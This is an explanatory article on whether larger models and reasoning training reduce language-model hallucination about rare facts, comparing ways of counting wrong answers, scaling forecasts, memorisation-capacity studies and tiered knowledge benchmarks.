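# Do larger models and reasoning training reduce hallucination about rare facts?

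## Rare facts, wrong answers and the three ways of counting them

Many people look things up with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are wrong far more often about obscure people and events than about famous ones, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Researchers call such wrong answers hallucinations. Developers have tried to improve the models by making them larger and, since late 2024, by training them to reason at length before answering. Whether either change reduces hallucination about rare facts depends heavily on how one counts wrong answers.

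In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, telling it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

This is a closed-book question, so the model must answer from its parameters, without a search engine or a supplied text. It can give the right date, give a wrong one, or abstain, which means declining to answer or replying with something like "I don't know". The three dates from DeepSeek-V3 were hallucinations, false factual statements given where "I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer.

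Researchers test models on fixed sets of such questions, called benchmarks. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Each question has one indisputable answer. PersonQA, which appears in OpenAI's system card (safety document) for o3 and o4-mini (2025), has questions on publicly available facts about people. AA-Omniscience, from the paper of that name by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

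Graders need a rule for separating correct, wrong and unattempted answers. Wei and colleagues illustrate theirs with a question about which Dutch footballer scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as wrong, because a false answer is wrong even when hedged. A reply that tells the user to look it up counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, partly correct, for an answer such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8.

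*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the training data or with the user's text. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and someone asks it, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under this definition. For birthdays and birthplaces, which do not change, the two definitions mostly cover the same answers, unless the training text was wrong.

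### How a fact gets into a model

A model's parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. A larger model has more parameters. During pretraining, software runs through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the next word a little better. The model learns facts through these adjustments. It can produce Dante's birthplace, for example, because having it in the parameters made sentences about Dante easier to predict.

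To answer correctly, a model must have the fact stored in its parameters (encoding) and produce it when asked (recall). A wrong answer looks the same whichever of these failed. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this difficulty in *Head-to-Tail*, where they use accuracy on simple questions as a stand-in for knowledge. Most researchers use accuracy this way, so when they write that a model "knows" a fact, they usually mean only that it answered correctly.

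Rare facts are hard for models not only because they are rare, but also because they can't be inferred from patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows patterns that recur in every document, so a model can correctly spell a sentence it has never seen. No pattern predicts a pet's birthday, so a model that didn't learn the date from its training text can only guess.

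After pretraining, developers turn the general text predictor into an assistant through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, which suits mathematics and programming. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI trains its o-series models, including o1 and o3, this way. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and for reasoning models it grows mainly with the length of the chain of thought.

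### Why most facts are rare

A long-tail fact is one that few training documents state. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how rare a fact is by counting documents. For Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, since a text that names both often states the link between them.

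The document count is only a rough measure of how often a fact appears. In a hand check of one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so perhaps only three or four of every ten counted documents give the fact. The count can also be too low. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt* that an article on the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo" or "the team", and a search for the full name misses those passages.

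The distribution is so lopsided that rough counts are enough to show its shape. Sun and colleagues sorted the people in the film database IMDb by popularity and cut the list into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The most popular group held 34,903 people, the second 87,645, and the last 7.1 million, or 98.3% of the list. On average, people in the last group are about one two-hundredth as popular as those in the first.

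Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web text as roughly following a power law of the kind known as Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the item at rank r turns up 1/r times as often as the most common item. The 90 items ranked from 11 to 100 then collect about as many mentions between them as the 900,000 items ranked from 100,001 to a million. (Badhe and his co-authors also count low-resource languages and specialist professional practice as part of the long tail, and they note that the field has no agreed definition. The narrower sense, single facts in few documents, is the one that closed-book benchmarks can test.)

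A plausible reason for this shape is that subjects people already write about attract more writing. A new book on Dante cites the older ones, and guidebooks, school worksheets and film reviews all mention his birthplace, Florence, in passing. A minor scientist's birthplace may appear once, on a faculty page, and nobody has a reason to repeat it. Using a different source of text changes little, because facts that are rare in one dataset are generally rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that the number of relevant documents per question correlated strongly between them, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

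SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience do not use such counts. Their makers selected questions that were hard for existing models, so the questions are only a proxy for rare facts, and some of the facts they ask about may not be rare.

### Three measures under one name

Accuracy, A, is the number of correct answers as a share of all questions. Nobody disagrees about that one. For wrong answers there are three measures in common use, with the same numerator and different denominators:

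- The wrong-answer share, H, divides wrong answers by all questions, abstentions included.
- The guess rate, g, divides them by the questions that the model did not answer correctly.
- The error rate among attempts divides them by the questions that the model tried to answer.

Suppose two models take the same invented test of 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
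| Wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy, A | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong-answer share, H | 40% | 30% |
| Guess rate, g | 40/80 = 50% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Error rate among attempts | 40/60 = 67% | 30/90 = 33% |

Model Y gives fewer wrong answers in total than Model X, and each answer it gives is much more likely to be right. But X does better on g, because it abstains on half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, while Y abstains on only a quarter.

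Which of the three measures is most useful depends on the purpose. H suits someone who sends a model thousands of questions and acts on every reply, because it gives the number of false statements to expect. The error rate among attempts is more useful to someone with a single answer to judge. For a developer, g comes closest to measuring whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. However, a model that never answers scores a perfect 0% on both g and H.

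"Hallucination rate" can mean any of these three measures. Sun and colleagues use the term for H, as does OpenAI in its post on hallucination, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call H the "hallucination ratio". Bang and colleagues divide by attempts. Wei and colleagues avoid the term in their scoring and report "correct given attempted", which is 100% minus the error rate among attempts; the revised benchmark *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps their metric. Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for g, as does the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes its hallucination rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated" and gives no denominator.

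*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, confuses two ways of counting wrong answers. It defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142% of the questions. The 88% is a guess rate, which covers only the 46% of questions the model did not get right, so the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

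### How a model can know more and still give more wrong answers

That last calculation is an instance of a general identity. On a test of N questions, a model fails to give a correct answer to (1 − A) × N of them. By definition, a share g of those are wrong answers. Dividing by N gives

H = (1 − A) × g.

For Model Y this is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, as in the table. The identity also holds when a benchmark grades some answers as partly correct, if those answers are counted among the questions not answered correctly, as they are in AA-Omniscience.

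A new model that knows more has a smaller (1 − A), which pulls H down. If it also guesses more readily, g pulls H up. H rises exactly when g grows by a larger factor than (1 − A) shrinks:

g(new) / g(old) > (1 − A(old)) / (1 − A(new)).

Suppose an old model has an accuracy of 20% and a guess rate of 30%. On 100 questions, it answers 20 correctly, gets 24 of the other 80 wrong and abstains on 56. Its successor has an accuracy of 50% and a guess rate of 60%, so it answers 50 correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 20. Wrong answers rise from 24 to 30 because the guess rate doubles, while the share of questions without a correct answer shrinks only by a factor of 1.6, from 80% to 50%. With a guess rate of 48%, the successor would have given 24 wrong answers, the same as the old model.

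Depending on the measure, the successor's hallucination doubles (g), rises by a quarter (H) or falls by almost a third (the error rate among attempts, which goes from 55% to 38%). The last measure improves because it depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones, and correct answers increase by a factor of 2.5 while wrong ones increase by a factor of 1.25.

For rare facts, H mostly follows g, because accuracy starts low. Doubling accuracy from 5% to 10% only lowers (1 − A) from 95% to 90%, and a rise in g from 50% to 53% is enough to cancel that gain. If a model never abstains, its guess rate is 100%, and every additional correct answer removes one wrong answer.

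The guess rate g only approximates how often a model guesses. It leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct. If a model attempts a share t of the questions it does not know, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, then g = t(1 − q)/(1 − tq). For birthdays, q is about 1/365, so g is almost equal to t. For a choice between two equally likely options, with t at 50%, g is 33%. Misremembered facts also count towards g, although a model that gives a wrong date with high confidence is not guessing in the ordinary sense.

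How often a model guesses also depends on the wording of the prompt, so comparing guess rates from different set-ups is risky. Jackson and colleagues instruct every model to answer only if it is confident. Zhao and colleagues gave a similar instruction but dropped it for two of their fourteen models after those two abstained on more than 80% of the questions.

A single combined score hides the distinction again. The net score of AA-Omniscience is A − H, in percentage points. The successor model above scores 50 − 30 = 20. So does a model with 30 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 60 abstentions, whose guess rate is 14%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* enters accuracy and the guess rate as separate components in the broader Intelligence Index, which is more informative than using the net score.

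Whether scale and reasoning training reduce hallucination about rare facts depends on how each affects A and g. Scale should raise A, since more parameters can hold more facts, but the rate matters. Under a log-linear trend, accuracy rises by a fixed number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. At four points per tenfold increase, going from 10% to 30% would take a model 100,000 times as large. The direction of reasoning training's effect is less obvious. A chain of thought brings in no new documents about Kalai's birthday, though it might help a model recall something it has encoded.

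The arithmetic does not tie g to A, but learning more arguably makes abstaining harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. OpenAI adds that estimating confidence takes much less computation than being accurate, so a larger model need not have a high guess rate.

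## The forecast that rare facts would need models of a quintillion parameters

In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues measured how much accuracy on rare facts improves with model size in BLOOM, a family of openly released models. Accuracy rose along a straight line, but so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) parameters to answer as well as people do. The largest BLOOM model had 176 billion parameters.

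Researchers who measured how much a model can store arrived at far smaller numbers. By one estimate, a model with a trillion parameters, a millionth of the size in the forecast, could hold all of Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. The figures differ mainly because having room for a fact is much easier than learning it from a handful of documents.

### Counting the documents behind a question

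Kandpal and colleagues first had to count how many training documents give the answer to each of thousands of questions. They used an entity linker, a program that finds mentions of people, places and things in a text and matches each one to a database entry, to index which documents mention which entities. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text from five training datasets took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

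They then ran the linker on two public question sets, TriviaQA (quiz questions) and Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google). For each question, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the answer entity (Florence) and the entity in the question that most often occurs alongside it (Dante). They discarded questions with no relevant documents, since those were probably linking errors.

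Only about 60% of the counted documents were even partly relevant, but counting pairs of entities still mattered. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also correlates with accuracy overall. But that correlation vanishes among questions whose two entities occur together in fewer than five documents, so models do no better on an obscure fact when it concerns a famous person.

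The researchers tested each model by showing it four sample questions with answers, then the real question, and letting it write until the end of the line. An answer counted as correct only if it matched one on the reference list, ignoring details like capital letters. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% for questions with about 10,000. The GPT-Neo models, a separate family with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Size helped too. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

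### Are rare questions just harder?

The correlation might have another cause, such as questions about rare facts also being harder in some other way. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents and sampled 100 from each group. They deleted every relevant document for those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the first model's higher accuracy.

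This is good evidence for common facts but weaker for rare ones, because the first model already did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so deleting those documents could hardly lower its score.

The human comparison covers the rare end. For some Natural Questions items, five people had each marked an answer with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Kandpal and colleagues scored one person against the other four and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Rare questions are therefore not harder to understand. (If anything they are easier, perhaps because they tend to ask for simple facts and the Wikipedia articles about rare subjects are shorter.)

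These people could consult the text, though, while the models answered from memory. For a fairer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, especially on rare facts, and the models, like the people, now scored higher on rarer questions. So the models could read and answer these questions but had lacked the facts.

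Models in practice aren't given the right passage, so Kandpal and colleagues also tested a keyword search that added the three best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt. Models did better with search than without it at every level of rarity. The gain was again largest for rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding passages about them. They considered search a more promising remedy than larger models, in large part because of the forecast.

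### Extending the line

The forecast came from plotting BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size, using only Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). When extended, the line reached the accuracy of people, or of a strong question-answering system that uses search and had trained on such questions, at more than 10¹⁸ parameters.

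On a log-linear trend that gains b percentage points per tenfold increase, the number of tenfold increases needed is

log₁₀(N(target) / N(now)) = (A(target) − A(now)) / b.

The slope b is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it have enormous effects. Suppose that a model with 176 billion parameters gets 20% of rare questions right and that the target is 60%. (These are invented figures, chosen to give results near the forecast.)

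| Points gained per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 6 | 6.7 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |

Doubling the slope from 5 to 10 points makes the required model 10,000 times smaller. Even raising it from 6 to 6.6 points makes the model four times smaller.

The slope is hard to estimate precisely because it depends heavily on the largest model. The BigScience project's paper *BLOOM* (2022) lists five models with between 0.56 and 7.1 billion parameters and a sixth with 176 billion. In the invented example with a slope of 6, if only the largest model had scored two points higher, a refitted line would reach 60% at a size about eleven times smaller. The six models span two and a half tenfold increases in size, and the forecast extends the line by almost seven more.

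Kandpal and colleagues' figures vary by about as much as this arithmetic suggests. They give one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) in their introduction, a thousandth of the number they give later in the paper. For the same gap in accuracy, making the line 1.8 times as steep reduces the larger figure to the smaller. They also fitted lines for BLOOM on TriviaQA and for GPT-Neo on both sets of questions. All of these lines imply that models would need to be dramatically larger, but by different amounts.

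A worse problem is that the true relationship may not be a straight line. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually bend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) models accuracy on questions of a given obscurity as an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Averaging several of these curves, for questions of different obscurity, gives a nearly straight line over a wide range, which may be why Li's overall fit to 93 later models is also roughly log-linear. But the forecast is about a single band of rare questions, for which an S-shaped curve is at least as plausible as a straight line.

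A straight line and an S-curve can give very different forecasts. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% might rise from 5% at the smallest BLOOM size to 20% at the largest. A straight line fitted to its values at the six BLOOM sizes has an R² of 0.97, nearly as high as the real fit's, and reaches 60% at about 7 × 10¹⁷ parameters. The curve reaches 60% at about 10¹⁴ parameters, several thousand times fewer. With a lower ceiling, it might never reach 60%. An R² of 0.98 on six models isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

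### How many facts fit in a model

Another approach is to measure how much information a model's parameters can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers. Because the details are random, one can calculate exactly how many bits of information they contain. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits, and a whole biography, excluding the name, contains 47.6.

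After enough training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, eight parameters can store a birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The largest BLOOM model could hold about seven billion of the invented biographies, not counting names. A model with a quintillion parameters could hold about five million such biographies for every person alive.

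Other experiments give different constants. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. The amount memorised grew with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement on another family of models and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter. The constant depends on the set-up, but these estimates differ by a factor of about five, which is small compared with a millionfold gap.

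In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) counted how many real facts a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. Most of the facts came from a table of company records, and some came from Wikidata. They found that the number of facts learned rises in proportion to model size, so they estimated that a model with a trillion parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary) could memorise all of Wikidata after 100 passes through it.

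This is an extrapolation too, and a long one, since their largest model had only half a billion parameters. But it is much less sensitive to errors in the slope than extending a log-linear trend. When capacity is proportional to size, a 10% error in the slope changes the answer by about 10%, whereas the same error changed the answer fourfold in the example above.

### Room is not enough

The storage experiments showed models each fact far more often than a rare fact appears in ordinary training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wordings, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures they stored 1 bit. Lu and colleagues found that models could accurately memorise almost nothing in fewer than about 35 passes, and that capacity kept rising until about 1,000. The questions behind the forecast had fewer than 100 relevant documents each, perhaps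 a third of which gave the answer, and BLOOM went through its training text roughly once, so many of these facts would have had only a few exposures.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a single exposure to a fact affects a model. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained versions of a model called OLMo, and tracked the probability that the model gave to the right words. The probability jumped just after each exposure, then faded as training moved on to other text.

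The gains add up until the model can produce the fact, but only if each new mention comes before the earlier gain has gone. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn a fact if the gap between mentions is longer than some limit, and that the gaps for long-tail facts are longer than that. If so, longer training on the same mix of text won't help. A larger model might, because the version with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. Versions that had already trained on more text did not gain more.

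How well a model learns rare facts also depends on the rest of its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the text "junk" biographies that almost never recurred, the models' capacity for the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20, although they still saw each useful one 100 times. Adding a special marker to the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. The marker added no parameters or exposures, so most of the loss can't have been due to having too few parameters.

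Lu and colleagues found that the order of training also matters. A model trained only on the longitudes of companies memorised 21% of them. When they then trained it on book authors, its score on the longitudes fell to zero. Ordinary pretraining mixes topics together, so forgetting should be less drastic, but the large amount of later text still makes a model more likely to forget a fact that appears only once, early on.

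Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer an explanation of why larger models do better in this competition. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up a fifth of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above a critical model size, accuracy jumped to more than 60%. This critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture.

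They argue that training puts a model's limited capacity where it reduces prediction errors most. In a small model, learning common patterns in web text reduces errors more than storing any biography. Only a larger model has capacity left for biographies after learning those patterns. On this view, the model size needed to learn a rare fact depends mostly on how much else in the training text is more useful for prediction, and little on the 16 bits of a birth date.

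This seems to me the best explanation of the gap between the two estimates, though nobody has tested it at anything near the forecast's scale. It gives another reason to distrust the straight line. If a fact is nearly unlearnable below some model size and easy to learn above it, results from small models are weak evidence about large ones, as Gu and colleagues warn. A real benchmark mixes facts with many different thresholds, which would smooth the jumps into a gradual rise, but that rise might not stay equally gradual over seven more tenfold increases in model size.

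### A forecast from 2022

The quintillion-parameter forecast is best read as reflecting how people built and tested models in 2022. Much has changed since, including the amount of training text. The largest BLOOM model trained on 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter, and the smaller ones on 341 billion. Morris and colleagues cite a later model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. Only 30% of BLOOM's training text was in English, according to *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023), while the test questions were all in English.

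Kandpal and colleagues considered larger datasets but expected little from them, because a fivefold increase usually brought only small gains. Their own curve allows a rough check. The largest BLOOM model gained at least 30 points on TriviaQA as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, five times as many documents would add about 7 points, and 40 times as many, roughly the step from BLOOM's training text to 15 trillion tokens, would add about 16. This assumes that mentions of a fact grow in proportion to the text, which they won't for a birthplace that appears on only one faculty page.

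The forecast is also based on only one family of models. GPT-Neo served as a check on the general pattern, but its largest model had only 20 billion parameters. The models in the test had to write the answer on a single line straight after the question, with no chance to reason, so we can't infer from the forecast what a reasoning model of the same size would recall.

Marking is another problem, because exact matching rejects correct answers whose wording isn't on the reference list. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite a question about Beijing's former name. The list had "Peking", but a model answered "Jicheng", which is also right. They checked the answers to 301 Natural Questions items by hand. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model answering from memory after seeing sample questions, scored 33.9% by exact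 match and 75.8% by human judgement. A system with search, apparently the same one that Kandpal and colleagues used as a target, scored 50.8% and 73.1%. InstructGPT was therefore about 17 points behind the search system by exact match but almost 3 points ahead by human judgement.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports a similar discrepancy for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, with about 80% by human judgement and 61.8% by matching words.

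These results cover all kinds of questions, so they don't show that any model had caught up on rare facts. We also don't know how many of BLOOM's correct answers were rejected by exact matching. But if it rejected a constant share of them, it lowered the measured slope by the same share, and as we saw, even a small change in the slope changes the forecast greatly.

Finally, Kandpal and colleagues forecast accuracy, but hallucination also depends on how often a model abstains. None of their sample answers was "I don't know", and their scoring would have counted an abstention as wrong. If a model can abstain, an accuracy of 20% is compatible with any wrong-answer share from 0% to 80%. The theoretical lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derive from facts seen only once does concern errors directly. Even if it took a quintillion parameters to learn most rare facts, a far smaller model could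 avoid inventing them by detecting which ones it hadn't learned.

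## What larger models have since learned, stored and failed to recall

The largest open models of 2026 have about nine times as many parameters as the largest BLOOM model, and they answer many questions about obscure facts that smaller models miss. A tenfold increase in size can add 30 percentage points of accuracy on facts that are slightly too obscure for the smaller model, but almost nothing on facts that are far too obscure for it. The strongest models also seem to have stored many facts that they fail to recall when asked a plain question.

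### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses 1,400 questions about facts that can't be predicted from patterns, such as founding years, sorted into seven tiers of 200. About a quarter of the questions ask for both a computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors, so a model that only guesses a popular field gets at most half credit.

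Li had GPT-5 write some of the questions, but about 82% of those were in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt specified. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata and publication databases.

Six models of increasing strength determine the tiers. The weakest is a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the fifth is Kimi K2.5 with a trillion, and the strongest is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. A question goes into the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, and into the seventh tier if all six fail.

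Li then fitted a straight line to the accuracy of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Averaged over the seven tiers, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). The slopes for the individual tiers differed greatly, and the table lists them with the accuracy of three of the models.

| Tier | Example | Points per tenfold increase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion |
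|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7.2 | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 | 51% | 81% | 96% |
| 4 | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 29.7 | 26% | 57% | 89% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 | 3% | 22% | 64% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
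| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 2.2 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Extending these slopes as straight lines gives very different forecasts. To go from 20% to 60%, a model would have to be about 60 times larger at the fifth tier's slope and about 10¹⁸ times larger at the seventh tier's. But a line based only on small models would badly underestimate larger models on the fifth tier. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answers almost none of that tier's questions and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion answers 3%, so a line through those two points would also call for an impossibly large model. DeepSeek V3 answers 64% and is only 84 times the size of the 8-billion model.

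The way Li built the tiers exaggerates this pattern. Li defined fifth-tier questions as those that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters missed and Kimi K2.5 answered correctly, so the jump is guaranteed for those two models. But Li did not use the three models in the table to set the tiers, and they show the same flat start and later rise.

### What a score of 20% on the rarest tier means

The best models score 22–28% on the seventh tier, but some of that is luck. SmolLM2, with only 360 million parameters, scores 18% there by answering every question. Its siblings with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters also guess almost every time but score only 2% and 3%, so guessing doesn't reliably produce such a high score. Li also identifies nine questions as too easy for the tier. A few others were there only because their reference answers were wrong. After Li corrected the answers, some models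 turned out to have been right, and the questions moved to the fifth tier.

Questions enter the seventh tier only if Gemini 3.1 Pro misses them, yet it scored 11% on that tier in the full test, which is another hint of noise.

A model's abstention rate helps separate luck from knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both score 20% on this tier, but GPT-5.5 answers another 72% of the questions wrong, while Claude Fable 5 answers 20% wrong and abstains on the rest. Claude Fable 5 is right on half of the questions it attempts, which blind guessing is very unlikely to achieve, so most of its score is probably knowledge. The same score is weaker evidence of knowledge for GPT-5.5 because it attempts 92% of the questions and gets most of them wrong.

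The guess rates of these two models are 90% and 25%. Li finds that guess rates vary by developer. On the three hardest tiers, Li reports hallucination rates of 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and 3–28% for Anthropic's Claude models. Li defines the hallucination rate as our g, but the reported figures mix two measures. The Gemma and Claude ranges roughly match H in the full results, while the 98–99% reported for GPT-4.1 matches g.

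The contrast remains if one uses g throughout. On the rarest tier, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters has a guess rate of 99%, while GPT-5 nano, which is even less accurate on these questions, has a rate of 7%. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it will guess.

### Which parameters count, and whether newer models do better

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few of them for each token. Their active parameters are therefore far fewer than their total parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

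Among 41 such models, Li found that total size predicts accuracy better than active size, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. It also affects how much computation is needed to learn rare facts, because a developer can add experts without proportionally increasing the computation per token.

The difference between 0.67 and 0.41 somewhat overstates the advantage of total over active parameters, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, an independent check of the benchmark's first version. Most of the active sizes lie between about 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. When they compared how well each measure recovered a model's true size, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones, so total size was only slightly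 better.

Newer models score barely higher on factual knowledge than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimates a gain of 0.13 points a month at fixed size (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions where reasoning helps, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

Sturb and LawrenceC give some reason to doubt that more frequent abstention, which lowers accuracy, is hiding a gain in newer models' knowledge. They tested the first version, whose scoring penalised wrong answers, with separate controls for each developer and each model family. The monthly trend stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every test. This leaves room for a modest improvement, but not for one as fast as on reasoning tests.

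The comparison begins well after BLOOM, so it doesn't measure how much the growth in training text between 2022 and 2023 helped. It does suggest that better training methods since then have helped little with rare facts, and that most of the progress among open models came from size.

We can't check this for closed models, because their developers don't publish the sizes. The first version of Li's paper estimated sizes from accuracy by using the fitted line in reverse, and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that negative tier scores were rounded up to zero in the released code, although the paper said they weren't. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed with much of the criticism, removed 89 questions and dropped the penalty for wrong answers.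 The revised estimate is about 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. None of these estimates can be used as evidence of how size affects accuracy, because they were inferred from accuracy.

### Rare facts about famous things

Li's data also help explain what makes a fact hard to learn. Among Wikidata subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name in 73% of cases but the right founding year in only 47%. For subjects with articles in one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, nearly all of which use its name, but the year it opened can still be a long-tail fact because few of them mention it.

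Some kinds of facts get repeated for reasons unrelated to fame. Models do 20 points better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because bibliographies contain so many publication dates. They do 31 points worse than predicted on the founding years of towns and other places. Li suggests that a town's founding year often appears only in the history section of one article, while most other texts about the town cover topics like weather, sport or transport.

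Citation counts and a related index explain only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognise a computer scientist. Models usually recognise researchers who are linked to very popular software or have their own Wikipedia page, even when their papers have few citations. Popularity is thus a rough proxy for the number of documents that state a fact, which Kandpal and colleagues tried to count directly.

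Models also hallucinate years especially often. Wrong answers made up 37–47% of the total on the founding-year questions, compared with less than 1% on questions about capitals. Any four-digit number looks like a plausible year, so a model that lacks the answer can easily produce one.

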